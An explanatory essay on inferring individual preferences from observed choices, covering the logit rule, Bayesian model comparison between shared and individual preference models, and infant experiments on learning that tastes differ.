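# Inferring individual preferences from observed choices: shared models, individual models and noise

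## What does it mean to infer a preference from a choice?

Preference inference means using people's choices to work out what they want. Economists do it to forecast demand, developmental psychologists study how small children do it, and AI researchers try to build systems that can do it. The choices they study are rarely consistent, because people differ from one another and the same person may choose differently on different days.

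Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each choose between tea and coffee on ten mornings. Ana takes tea nine times and Ben six. Perhaps Ana likes tea a good deal and Ben hardly cares. Or perhaps they have the same mild taste for tea, and Ana happened to choose it more often in those two weeks. The second explanation is plausible, because two people who each take tea with a probability of three in four will differ by at least three cups in roughly one ten-day stretch out of five. To decide between the explanations, a learner (a child, an economist, a computer program) first needs an account of how wanting something leads to choosing it.

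### Utility and the logit choice rule

Utility is a number for how much a person wants an option. Only the gap between two utilities matters for a choice, so someone who values tea at 5 and coffee at 3 chooses between them in the same way as someone who values them at 2 and 0. The concept of utility rests on Gérard Debreu's 1954 theorem that any preference ranking that meets certain rationality conditions has a utility function that reproduces it. Nobody can observe that function directly, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the learner's job as recovering it from observed choices.

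If Ana always took the option with more utility, she would drink tea ten mornings out of ten. She had one coffee, so the model needs room for it. The logit choice rule (also called the Luce or Boltzmann rule) makes the probability of choosing an option rise exponentially with its utility divided by a noise level. Write T and C for the utilities of tea and coffee, and s for the noise level:

P(tea) = exp(T/s) / [exp(T/s) + exp(C/s)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(T − C)/s)]

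With a gap T − C of 2 and a noise level of 1, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the probability of tea is 1/1.135, or 0.88, which is about seven mornings in eight. At a noise level of 4, the same gap gives only 0.62. A gap of 4 at noise level 2 gives 0.88 again, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise level. A strong preference with a lot of noise can therefore produce the same choice probabilities as a milder one with less noise. The usual solution is to set the noise level to 1 and measure utility in those units. AI researchers tend to write the rule with a "rationality parameter" β, which is one divided by the noise level. Choice is completely random when β is zero and always optimal when β is infinite (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

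Two different arguments lead to this formula. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when other options join the menu. The other argument assumes that people always choose the option with the highest utility, and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. *Logit* (Train, 2003) splits utility into a part that the researcher can model and an unknown part. If the unknown parts are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail to the right), then to an observer, a person who always takes the best option is indistinguishable from someone who follows the logit rule. The economist Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974. If the unknown parts are normally distributed instead, the result is an older model by Louis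 Thurstone, which gives much the same probabilities for a choice between two drinks.

Luce's axiom fails in some simple cases. Suppose someone drinks tea half the time and coffee half the time, then finds a second, nearly identical tea on the shelf. Under the logit rule, their share of coffee should drop to a third, but surely they would still drink coffee about half the time. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles of different colours. The problem does not arise when only two drinks are on offer.

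Another weakness of the logit rule does affect the two-drink case. The rule assumes that how erratic a choice is depends only on the utility gap between the options. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also considers models that divide this gap by a separate term for how hard the options are to compare. For example, hardly anyone would choose a cup of tea over the same cup with a free biscuit, even though the utility gap is tiny. If the gap between tea and coffee were the same size, people would waver. The simple rule is adequate for a single choice repeated every morning, because the difficulty of the comparison stays roughly fixed.

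### From choices to beliefs about utilities

The logit rule gives the probability of choices given utilities, but a learner has to infer utilities from choices, and can do so with Bayes' rule. The probability of some utilities given the choices is proportional to the probability of the choices given those utilities, multiplied by the prior, which is the probability the learner assigned to those utilities before seeing the choices. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum set out the calculation this way in *Learning Structured Preferences*, using the logit rule for the probability of the choices.

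Consider a small example in which the noise level is 1 and the gap can take only three values, which are 2 in favour of tea, zero, or 2 in favour of coffee. The learner starts by giving each a probability of one third. Ana then chooses tea once. The probability of that choice is 0.88, 0.50 or 0.12 under the three hypotheses. These add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives the new beliefs: 0.59 for a taste for tea, 0.33 for indifference and 0.08 for a taste for coffee. One cup shifts the learner's beliefs a fair amount, but Ana could still easily be indifferent. After all ten of her mornings, the learner gives a taste for tea a probability of 0.97. After Ben's ten mornings, the learner gives indifference a probability of 0.91 and a taste for tea 0.09.

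To predict the next cup, the learner averages the logit probabilities over the hypotheses, weighting each by its current belief in that hypothesis. The predicted probability of tea is 0.87 for Ana and 0.53 for Ben.

The evidence a choice provides depends on the other options available. If the kitchen has run out of coffee, Ana takes tea with probability 1 whichever drink she prefers, so the learner's beliefs about her preferences don't change. Even with both drinks in stock, past choices never fully determine a person's preferences, as Bergen and colleagues remark. Observing Ana on more mornings narrows the range of plausible utilities but still leaves more than one possibility.

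Models used in practice replace the three hypotheses with a continuous range. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) models how young children might learn what others like, using a normal prior centred on zero. It calculates the utility of an option by adding up the utilities of its features. Ana's record then gives evidence about drinks she has never encountered. If she likes low caffeine, she will probably like a herbal infusion as well. Adding up utilities is an assumption, which Bergen and colleagues relax for complementary goods, such as bicycle wheels and a frame.

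### What the word "noise" covers

Noise is the variation in a person's choices that their stable preferences do not explain, and it can have very different causes. The one time Ana had coffee, she may have pressed the wrong button on the machine. She may have known something the observer did not, such as that the milk had gone off. Or her taste may have changed for a day because she had slept badly and wanted the caffeine.

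Anyone who wants to serve Ana should care whether she drank black coffee by mistake or because the milk was sour. They can learn nothing about her preferences from a mistake, but sour milk is a good reason to drink coffee black, and a learner whose model included the state of the milk would have predicted her choice. Noise in this sense is partly due to the observer's ignorance, so it shrinks when the observer learns more, even if Ana behaves exactly as before.

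Psychologists and economists have disagreed about the source of the randomness in observed choices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper to their Nobel prize, contrasts Thurstone and Luce, who treat individual choice as inherently random, with McFadden, who treats each person's choice as fully determined and attributes the apparent randomness to the analyst's lack of information. McFadden had pointed out that economists could still use the psychologists' formulas, because one person who draws fresh tastes at every choice is formally equivalent to many people with fixed but different tastes who choose once each.

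Choices vary both between people and within one person. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, separate these two kinds of variation and cite a series of experiments in which people reversed their choices in apparently identical situations a short time apart.

Confusing choices with preferences can produce a spurious finding. For half a century, experiments have suggested that people are more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they put a value on each, and some researchers concluded that stable preferences do not exist. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) showed that people with stable preferences need not give the same percentage of cautious responses under both methods if they differ from one another and both measurements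 are noisy. Across two collections of several hundred experiments each, 80 to 90% of the results were statistically compatible with stable preferences. The researchers then linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, assumed that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, and rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. The group percentages had therefore hidden evidence against stability, though the rejections could also mean that the assumption of normal distributions is wrong.

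Systematic error, such as always taking the item at the front of the shelf, does not average out as random error does, because it pushes choices in the same direction every time.

### Shared, individual and hierarchical models

Ana and Ben now get a new colleague, Cleo, and the learner has to guess what she will drink. The guess depends on what the learner assumes about how people's preferences are related.

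In a shared model, all agents have the same preferences, and any differences in their choices are noise. Lucas and colleagues call this Model 1. The learner has only one gap to estimate, so it pools the twenty cups, fifteen of them tea, and assigns a probability of 0.79 to a taste for tea and 0.21 to indifference. It then predicts that Ana, Ben and Cleo will each choose tea with a probability of 0.80.

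In an individual model (their Model 2), each agent has its own preferences, and the learner estimates them from that agent's choices alone. The learner therefore can't infer anything about Cleo from Ana's and Ben's cups. Until Cleo chooses something, the learner has only the prior, which gives an even chance.

A hierarchical model also gives each agent its own preferences, but it treats them as drawn from a population whose average and spread the learner estimates too. In the three-gap example, suppose the learner starts by treating every possible mix of tea lovers, coffee lovers and indifferent people as equally likely. Ana and Ben are two draws from that mix, and their choices make tea lovers seem somewhat more common than coffee lovers, so the forecast for Cleo rises to 0.58. Economists have used such models for decades. In McFadden's survey, taste weights already vary across the population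 around a mean. Mixed logit, the modern form, averages the logit rule over such a spread of tastes.

Then Cleo takes one coffee.

| Probability that the next cup is tea | Ana | Ben | Cleo, before any choice | Cleo, after one coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Individual model | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

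(The figures for Ana and Ben are from before Cleo chose coffee.) The shared model still forecasts tea for Cleo, although her only observed choice was coffee, and that choice lowers its forecast of tea for Ana to 0.68. The individual model switches its forecast for Cleo to coffee after that single choice. A learner can use the evidence to judge how much to believe each model by applying Bayes' rule again, with the models as the hypotheses.

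### What the two errors cost

Suppose the office buys a machine that uses the shared model to pour everyone's drink before they arrive. It pours tea for Cleo. If she prefers coffee, the machine gives her the wrong drink every morning, and more data from her tea-drinking colleagues only strengthens the prediction of tea. The same error affects anyone whose preference differs from the majority's.

If the machine uses the individual model, it pours Cleo coffee. But a person with a gap of 2 in favour of tea still takes coffee about one morning in eight, and Cleo may be such a person. If so, the machine has treated noise as an individual difference and is acting on a preference she doesn't have. A few more mornings of free choice would probably correct the error, but a machine that pours without asking stops collecting those choices.

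Value learning aims to have an AI system learn what people want from their behaviour and choices, so that its designers need not write the goals down by hand. One branch, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* contrasts this with imitation, which works well when the observer and the person observed have similar goals, whereas inferring rewards allows learning even from people with very different goals. Another branch, reinforcement learning from human feedback, asks people to compare a system's outputs and trains the system towards the ones they favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe both branches as assuming that people approximately maximise some reward, an approximation most often modelled with the logit rule. They doubt that this rule is enough, because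 people err in systematic ways and their reasons for acting do not always reduce to a single number. The designer also has to decide, as the designer of the drinks machine did, whether one set of utilities can represent all of the system's users.

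## How does a learner choose between one shared preference and many individual ones?

When Ana and Ben drink different amounts of tea, a learner can consider both that they share the same taste and that their tastes differ, without deciding in advance. It works out how probable the observed amounts are under each hypothesis, then shifts its belief towards the one that makes them more probable. Lucas and colleagues proposed that small children discover in roughly this way that other people want different things.

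The shared model (Model 1) draws one set of tastes for everybody from a normal distribution, while the individual model (Model 2) draws separately for each person from the same distribution. Both therefore allow the same range of tastes for any one person, and they differ only in whether a learner can infer anything about Ben's tastes from Ana's cups.

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a multiplication:

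odds after the choices = odds before the choices × P(choices | individual) / P(choices | shared)

The odds are for the individual model against the shared one, and the fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 3 triples these odds, and a Bayes factor of one third divides them by three.

### The marginal likelihood

The individual model doesn't give Ana's record one fixed probability, because the probability depends on her taste. If she loves tea, nine cups out of ten are quite likely, and if she dislikes it they are nearly impossible. P(choices | individual) is the marginal likelihood, which averages these probabilities over all the tastes the model allows, weighting each taste by its prior probability. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) defines it as the probability that the model would generate exactly the observed data if its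 parameters were drawn at random from the prior.

When each model is given its best-fitting preferences, the individual model always fits the observed choices at least as well as the shared model, because it includes the case where Ana and Ben have the same taste. MacKay (2003) points out in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* that choosing by best fit inevitably leads to models with too many parameters, which predict new data badly.

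The smallest case shows how averaging avoids this. A person's tea rate is the probability that they take tea. In this example, the learner starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. This flat prior replaces the normal prior on utilities because it gives exact answers. Tewari's lecture notes, *Discrete Binary Distributions* (2025), work through the same problem with a coin. After one head, a learner with a flat prior gives the next head a probability of 2/3.

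Suppose Ana and Ben take one cup each. Under the shared model, Ana takes tea with probability 1/2, and if she does, Ben also takes tea with probability 2/3, so the probability of two teas is 1/3. Two coffees also have a probability of 1/3, and the two mixed records have 1/6 each. Under the individual model, Ana's cup doesn't affect the forecast for Ben, so each of the four records has a probability of 1/4. Because each model's probabilities must add up to one, the individual model's higher probability of disagreement leaves less for agreement. If both take tea, the Bayes factor for the individual model over the shared model is (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75. This slightly favours the shared model, although the individual model could have fitted the two cups just as well.

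### A worked example with two tea drinkers

For longer records, start with one person. If Ana's tea rate is p, the probability of k teas and n − k coffees in a particular order is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Averaging over all rates from 0 to 1 gives her marginal likelihood:

∫₀¹ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dp = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! = 1 / [(n + 1) C(n,k)]

Here C(n,k) is the number of orders in which k teas can fall among n cups. Under a flat prior, every total from 0 to n teas is equally probable, so each total has a probability of 1/(n + 1), which is split equally among the possible orders for that total.

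Suppose Ana takes tea on four mornings out of five and Ben on three out of five.

- Ana's marginal likelihood is 1/(6 × 5), or 1/30, and Ben's is 1/(6 × 10), or 1/60.
- The individual model treats the two people as independent, so it multiplies these and gets 1/1,800.
- The shared model has one tea rate for all ten cups, seven of them tea, and gets 1/(11 × 120), or 1/1,320.
- The Bayes factor for the individual model is 1,320/1,800, or 0.73.

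A learner that began with even odds between the shared and individual models now gives the shared model a probability of 0.58. This probability rose even though Ana's choices differ from Ben's, because their choices are more probable under the shared model than under the individual model.

With any two records of n cups each, containing k₁ and k₂ teas, the same steps give:

Bayes factor = (2n + 1) C(2n, k₁ + k₂) / [(n + 1)² C(n,k₁) C(n,k₂)]

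If Ana and Ben keep choosing tea 80% and 60% of the time, the Bayes factor in favour of separate preferences is only 0.85 after 20 mornings, but it rises to 2.4 after 50 and 19 after 100. A larger difference takes fewer mornings to detect. With rates of 80% and 20%, the Bayes factor is 3.1 after five mornings and 16 after ten. In the original fortnight, Ana chose tea nine times and Ben six, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.28 and barely changes the learner's relative confidence in the two models.

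### Why the flexible model needs more data

Occam's razor is the advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits. MacKay shows that the marginal likelihood favours simpler explanations even without a built-in preference for simplicity. His example is a picture of a tree with part of a box visible on each side of the trunk, both parts the same height and colour. There may be one box behind the tree or two, but two boxes would match only by coincidence. With rough guesses at how many sizes and colours a box could have, the odds are around 1,000 to 1 for a single box, even if both explanations started out equally probable.

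If Ana and Ben have nearly the same tea rate, the individual model treats that in the same way, as a coincidence between two separate draws. MacKay measures the cost by splitting the marginal likelihood, approximately, into the fit at the best parameter values and an "Occam factor", the fraction of the prior range that is still plausible once the data are in. The individual model has two tea rates to pin down where the shared model has one, so it loses a second such fraction. For the 80% and 60% drinkers, the split looks like this:

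| Mornings each | How many times better two rates fit than one | Occam penalty on the second rate | Bayes factor for the individual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 11 | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 125 | 0.15 | 19 |

Each Bayes factor is the product of the two numbers before it. The penalty grows with more data because a longer record narrows down each rate and leaves less of the prior range plausible. It grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of mornings. The advantage in fit grows exponentially, because each further morning multiplies it by about the same amount. So if two people have a real and stable difference in preference, enough data will favor the model with separate preferences, however small the difference is.

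The shared model's early lead is small when people make only one kind of choice, but it can become large when they make many. Suppose Ana and Ben also choose between nine other pairs of drinks, a person's taste in one pair doesn't predict their taste in the others, and after ten mornings each pair shows the same 80% and 60% split. The Bayes factor for one pair is 0.71. The factors for ten pairs multiply to about 0.03, or 30 to 1 in favour of one set of tastes for both people. A child who watches its family eat sees many kinds of choice, so its situation is closer to this one than to the single choice between tea and coffee.

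### A simulated child at the family table

Lucas and colleagues simulated such a child, with a parent and a sibling whose tastes in food are similar to its own but distinct. The researchers picked the foods, their features and everyone's preferences by hand, aiming to stay consistent with published findings on what adults and children like. Each choice is among four foods. The child has no direct access to its own preferences. It learns them by watching its own choices, and it sees ten times as many of these as of the others' choices. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers gave the child direct knowledge of its own tastes. A new person then picks broccoli over the goldfish crackers that the child prefers, and the child has to predict what she wants next. The set-up copies an experiment in which most 14-month-olds offered crackers and most 18-month-olds offered broccoli.

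The simulated child doesn't commit to either model. Its forecast is an average of the two, weighted by how much it believes each:

P(broccoli) = P(Model 1 | choices) × P(broccoli | choices, Model 1) + P(Model 2 | choices) × P(broccoli | choices, Model 2)

Model 2 bases its forecast for the new person on her one choice of broccoli. Model 1 treats all the choices at the table as if one person had made them. Most of those choices are the child's own, so Model 1 predicts crackers. As the child sees more meals, the small differences within the family become too regular for Model 1 to explain as noise. The child then shifts toward Model 2, and the forecast changes from crackers to broccoli. This shift requires only more observed choices, not a change in how the child reasons.

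With equal prior belief in the two models, the simulation, averaged over 15 runs, also predicts that egocentric offers (crackers for the broccoli eater) first become more common and then decline, a pattern the experiment did not show. When the child has seen only a few family choices, the new person's choice of broccoli is a large share of the evidence, and it favours Model 2 because it differs from the others. As the child sees more family meals, that choice becomes a smaller share of the evidence, and Model 1 becomes more probable for a while.

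The tea example shows the same rise and fall. Ana and Ben, who choose tea 80% and 60% of the time, stand in for the family, and Cleo, the new colleague, has chosen coffee once. The table shows the learner's predicted probability that Cleo's next cup will be tea.

| Mornings seen from Ana and Ben, each | Equal prior belief in the models | Prior of 0.9 on the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
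| 5 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

In the first row, the learner has seen only that Cleo chose coffee, and the two models give the same forecast. As the learner sees what the colleagues drink, the shared model shifts the forecast towards tea, until the learner stops believing in that model.

Lucas and colleagues suggested that the children's behaviour may not show the rise because children start out favouring the simpler model. When they gave Model 1 a prior probability of 0.9, the predictions came closer to the proportions of crackers and broccoli the children offered. In the tea version, the same prior lifts the forecasts of tea and delays their fall, but doesn't remove the rise. The better match only modestly supports the suggestion, because the researchers introduced the 0.9 prior to account for results they already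 had. The experiment also compared only two ages, so it could easily have missed a rise that ended before 14 months. Lucas and colleagues also mention the alternative of treating the rise as a new prediction and testing it by following the same children over time.

The ten-to-one imbalance deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It explains why Model 1's forecast is egocentric rather than an average of the family, but it also slows the comparison between the models. With five mornings each from Ana and Ben, the Bayes factor was 0.73. If the learner sees 50 of Ana's mornings and still only five of Ben's, at the same rates, it is 0.78. The 45 extra mornings let the learner estimate Ana's taste very precisely but hardly help it decide whether Ben shares that taste. On this account, a child's own choices, however many it sees, are poor evidence that people differ unless it also sees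 enough of somebody else's.

### How much depends on the prior over preferences

All the Bayes factors so far assume that any tea rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first cup. A learner might know better. Perhaps everyone in this office leans towards tea to some degree, so that rates lie between 0.5 and 1. Or a researcher might want to assume as little as possible, and put a very wide normal distribution on the utility gap between tea and coffee, with a standard deviation of 10. Here are the Bayes factors for the individual model under each assumption, with the same 80% and 60% records:

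| Prior for each taste | 5 mornings | 20 mornings | 50 mornings | 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea rate anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | 0.97 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 37 |
| Tea rate anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 19 |
| Utility gap normal, standard deviation 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 4.1 |

With the same cups observed over 20 mornings, the individual model is slightly ahead under the narrow prior, while the shared model is ahead by five to one under the very wide one.

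*Bayesian inference* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that a marginal likelihood is roughly inversely proportional to the range of the prior. This explains most of the difference between the first two rows. Halving the range doubles the marginal likelihood once for each tea rate in the model, so the individual model, with two rates, gains a factor of four, and the shared model, with one, gains a factor of two. The Bayes factor in favor of the individual model therefore doubles. The gain is smaller with short records because, with so few cups from Ben, a good part of the plausible range for his tea rate lies below 0.5.

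The last row shows that a wide prior can favor extreme tastes, even though it looks uninformative. A standard deviation of 10 on the utility gap implies a probability of about 0.65 that a person takes the same drink on at least 99 mornings out of 100. Neither Ana nor Ben is nearly that consistent. The individual model wastes most of its prior probability on extreme tastes twice, once for each of them, while the shared model does so only once.

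The choice of prior matters far less when the learner is only estimating one person's taste. In *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, an earlier paper on children's inferences about toys, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues varied the variance of the prior on each preference. The fit to the children's choices hardly changed once the variance was above 1. They plotted their predictions for a variance of 2, which for two drinks gives the utility gap a standard deviation of 2. A flat prior on the tea rate gives the gap a standard deviation of 1.8, so it is a fair stand-in for their prior. (At 20 mornings each, their prior gives a Bayes factor of about 0.8 instead of 0.85.) But the good fit across variances does not make the comparison between Models 1 and 2 equally robust to the prior. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*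 (2020) warns that marginal likelihoods remain highly sensitive to the prior even when the data are strong, whereas parameter estimates do not.

Doctors often need to know whether two groups have the same rate of some outcome. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares two Bayesian tests for this. The more popular test gives each group its own rate with an independent prior, flat by default, which makes it exactly the tea calculation. The other test uses log odds, which under the logit rule equal utility gaps at noise level 1. It puts one prior on the average of the two groups' log odds and another on the difference between them.

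Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, both drink tea on all 100 mornings. The first test favours a single shared rate by 51 to 1, and the second by only 1.4 to 1. The first test uses independent flat priors, so Ana's record gives no information about Ben's rate, and their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if they had separate rates. Under the second test, someone whose colleague always drinks tea will probably drink it nearly always too, whether or not their tastes are identical, so the agreement is only weak evidence for a shared rate.

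The two tests can give opposite results. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo died of a heart attack, against 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. The first test gives odds of about 20 to 1 that aspirin makes no difference, while the second gives odds of about 5 to 1 that it does. Dablander and colleagues recommend the second, partly because knowing one group's rate almost always tells a researcher something about the other's, which the first test ignores. The same objection applies to Model 2, which treats a parent's tastes as no guide to her child's.

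This sensitivity is arguably a virtue. *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis* (2013) mentions the view that, if the marginal likelihood is meant to work as Occam's razor, the comparison should reward a precise prior. Someone who predicted that the whole office leans towards tea, for example, took a risk and was right. The paper also reports the advice of the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery to check how the answer changes under other priors. For the tea drinkers, this check shows that the individual model is ahead under all three priors at 100 mornings, but that at 20 the leading model depends on the prior.

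### When the shared model wins for lack of data

Ana and Ben have different tastes in this example (80% and 60%), but under the flat prior the Bayes factor stays below 1 until between 25 and 30 mornings each. A learner that stopped at 20 mornings each and chose the model with the higher marginal likelihood would wrongly infer that they share one preference.

It would be wrong to call that evidence of a common preference. If the shared model's probability starts at one half and the records keep to the true rates, it never rises above 0.58 during this stretch. A Bayes factor of 0.85 is hardly evidence at all. On the usual verbal scale, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 in either direction is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and more than 10 is strong. Dablander and colleagues quote this scale but insist that a Bayes factor is a continuous measure.

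A learner can check whether it has enough data to detect a difference by calculating what the Bayes factor would have been if the records had matched. Suppose Ben, like Ana, had taken tea on 80% of mornings. After five mornings the Bayes factor would have been 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the records that differ. These values are so close that the shared model's win after five mornings is only weak evidence that Ana and Ben share a preference. After 100 mornings the Bayes factor is 0.14 for matching records and 19 for differing ones, so the learner can tell the two cases apart.

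Evidence that two people share a preference also builds up slowly, even when they do. If both take tea exactly half the time, the Bayes factor in favour of the shared model is 2.0 after ten mornings each and only 5.7 after 100. The individual model allows two people to have nearly equal tastes, and ruling out every small difference takes a great many observations. The data therefore tend to favour the shared model early but only weakly, whereas strong evidence for the individual model, when it is right, comes later.

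The individual model can lose this comparison and still predict the next cup better. After 20 mornings each, it gives tea a probability of 0.77 for Ana and 0.59 for Ben, while the shared model gives 0.69 for both. If their true rates are 80% and 60%, the individual model is already closer for each of them, though this case is slightly lucky, since 20 cups will often stray from the true rate. The Bayes factor still slightly favours the shared model because, as MacKay explains, the marginal likelihood reflects how well a model predicted all the data, starting with the first observation. That includes the individual model's poor forecasts from the first few mornings, when it had almost no data on either colleague. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* argues more generally that the model most likely to have produced the data need not be the one that predicts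 new data best. An office that wants to pour the right drink tomorrow should care more about predicting new data. MacKay's recommendation, which reduces the problem without removing it, is to keep both models and average their forecasts, as the simulated child does, so that a small lead for the shared model never rules out the individual one.

However, averaging can't add a missing model, and neither model describes the simulated family, whose tastes are similar but distinct. Model 1 treats the three people's preferences as identical, while Model 2 treats them as unrelated. Model 2 is eventually favored only because a long enough record of choices can't be reconciled with identical tastes. By then the child has correctly learned that its sibling's preferences are not its own, but under Model 2 it can't use the sibling's choices to guess what a new person might like, which would require a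 hierarchical model.

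## Do children learn that preferences are personal in this way?

Lucas and colleagues attribute the change in children's behaviour to the choices the children have seen. If they are right, an infant who watches people disagree should give up the shared model sooner than an infant of the same age who watches them agree. Comparing younger and older children can't test this, because an 18-month-old also has four more months of language, memory and practice at handing things over than a 14-month-old. A training experiment with 40 infants, which builds on an older experiment with crackers and broccoli, tests it more directly.

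### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, put two bowls in front of children aged 14 or 18 months, one with goldfish crackers and one with raw broccoli. The children had 45 seconds to taste, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. She showed half the children delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and showed the other half the reverse. Then she held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

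| Children who gave the food the adult liked | Adult liked crackers | Adult liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 13 of 18 | 1 of 8 |
| 18 months | 22 of 29 | 18 of 26 |

The two age groups differ only when the adult liked broccoli. Under a flat prior, the data in that column favour separate rates for the two groups over a common rate by about 21 to 1, which is strong evidence even with only eight younger children.

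Of the 81 children aged 14 months in the experiment, 55 gave the adult nothing. Refusals were more common when she liked broccoli (34 of 42 children, leaving only eight who responded) than when she liked crackers (21 of 39). Repacholi and Gopnik suspect that some of the children who refused had noticed that her taste conflicted with their own and didn't know what to make of it. If so, the eight who responded were the least puzzled, and "1 of 8" exaggerates how egocentric children of that age are.

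Responses also varied with age among the 18-month-olds. Of those who saw the adult enjoy broccoli, the younger half gave it to her 7 times out of 14 and the older half 11 times out of 12. This could be a rapid change over a few weeks, but the groups are small and the true difference might be much smaller.

Children with siblings did no better than children without. This is slight evidence against the idea that experience drives the change, because living with a sibling gives a child daily evidence that tastes differ. But few of the children had siblings, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect.

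### What else was in the box

The adult in that experiment made her tastes obvious through her facial expressions. Usually an observer sees only what people choose and has to consider what other options were available, as in the example of the kitchen that had run out of coffee.

Suppose Ana pulls five sachets from a large box of tea and coffee, and all five are tea. The learner starts from the same three equally probable utility gaps as before and applies the logit rule, treating each sachet as a separate option.

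| Share of tea in the box | Chance that an indifferent person takes five teas | Learner's belief that Ana likes tea |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.998 |

From a box that is mostly coffee, someone who didn't care would almost never come up with five teas.

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) tested this with preschoolers, using a puppet that took five toys of one kind from boxes in which that kind made up 100%, 50% or 18% of the contents. Children inferred that the puppet had a preference when random sampling would not explain its choices, and Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2015), in *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences*, note that even 20-month-olds do so. Ma and Xu (2011) asked whether toddlers would use the same cue to infer that someone's taste differed from their own. Two-year-olds did, but when the box held only the toy they found boring,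 they still assumed that the other person shared their taste. Sixteen-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern.

The inference relies on the assumption that people with no preference grab whatever comes to hand. If Ana decides on tea before she opens the box, she will find some in either box, so five teas from the mostly-coffee box are no stronger evidence of a preference than five from the half-and-half box. Children may well assume that a puppet with no preference, rummaging in a box of toys, would grab whatever comes to hand, but this assumption would be less natural for someone reading a menu.

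Hu and colleagues asked whether children can also tell how much someone likes a thing. A puppet called Duckie chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although Duckie had chosen B more often in total, 25 of 31 preschoolers said that he liked A more. In a second experiment, Duckie no longer chose A every time (he chose A five times out of six and B seven times out of eleven), and 24 of 35 children still said A. The children also guessed whether Duckie would prefer each toy to a new one. In the first experiment, 24 of the 31 thought he would prefer A, 19 thought he would prefer B and 12 thought he would prefer C.

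So children of about four seem to respond to the proportion of choices, as a logit learner would. Hu and colleagues concede that the children could instead have counted how often Duckie rejected each toy, since toy A had the fewest rejections in both experiments.

### Training infants to see that people differ

Doan, Denison and colleagues, including Lucas and Gopnik, tried to produce this change in the laboratory in *Learning to reason about desires* (2015). They gave 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months a version of the broccoli task in which the adult always disliked the infant's favourite food. Fifteen infants gave her the food she liked, 34 gave her the other food and six gave her nothing. The 40 who did not give her the food she liked went on to the training.

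Half of them watched two adults with opposite tastes in toys. One adult cheered at each of three dogs she took out of a jar and said "Eww!" at each of three trucks, and the other did the reverse. They later did the same with monkeys and planes. One adult also showed a taste in food opposite to the infant's. The other 20 infants saw just as many reactions, but the two adults agreed about the toys, and the adult who tasted the food agreed with the infant.

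All the infants then took the food test again with new foods, once straight after the training and once about 24 hours later. Another experiment, shown in the last column, repeated the training with opposite tastes but changed the final test.

| Infants who gave the food the adult liked | Adults had opposite tastes | Adults had the same tastes | Experiment 2: opposite tastes in training, adult shares the infant's taste in the final test |
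|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Straight after training | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| A day later | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The main result is the difference between 15 and 7. Doan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 from a chi-squared test. An exact test, which is safer for groups of this size, gives about 0.025.

The comparison group matters because a single offer of food is a noisy measure. All of these infants had failed the first test, yet seven of the 20 who saw only agreement passed the next one. Without a comparison group, a rise from 0 to 7 would have looked like learning.

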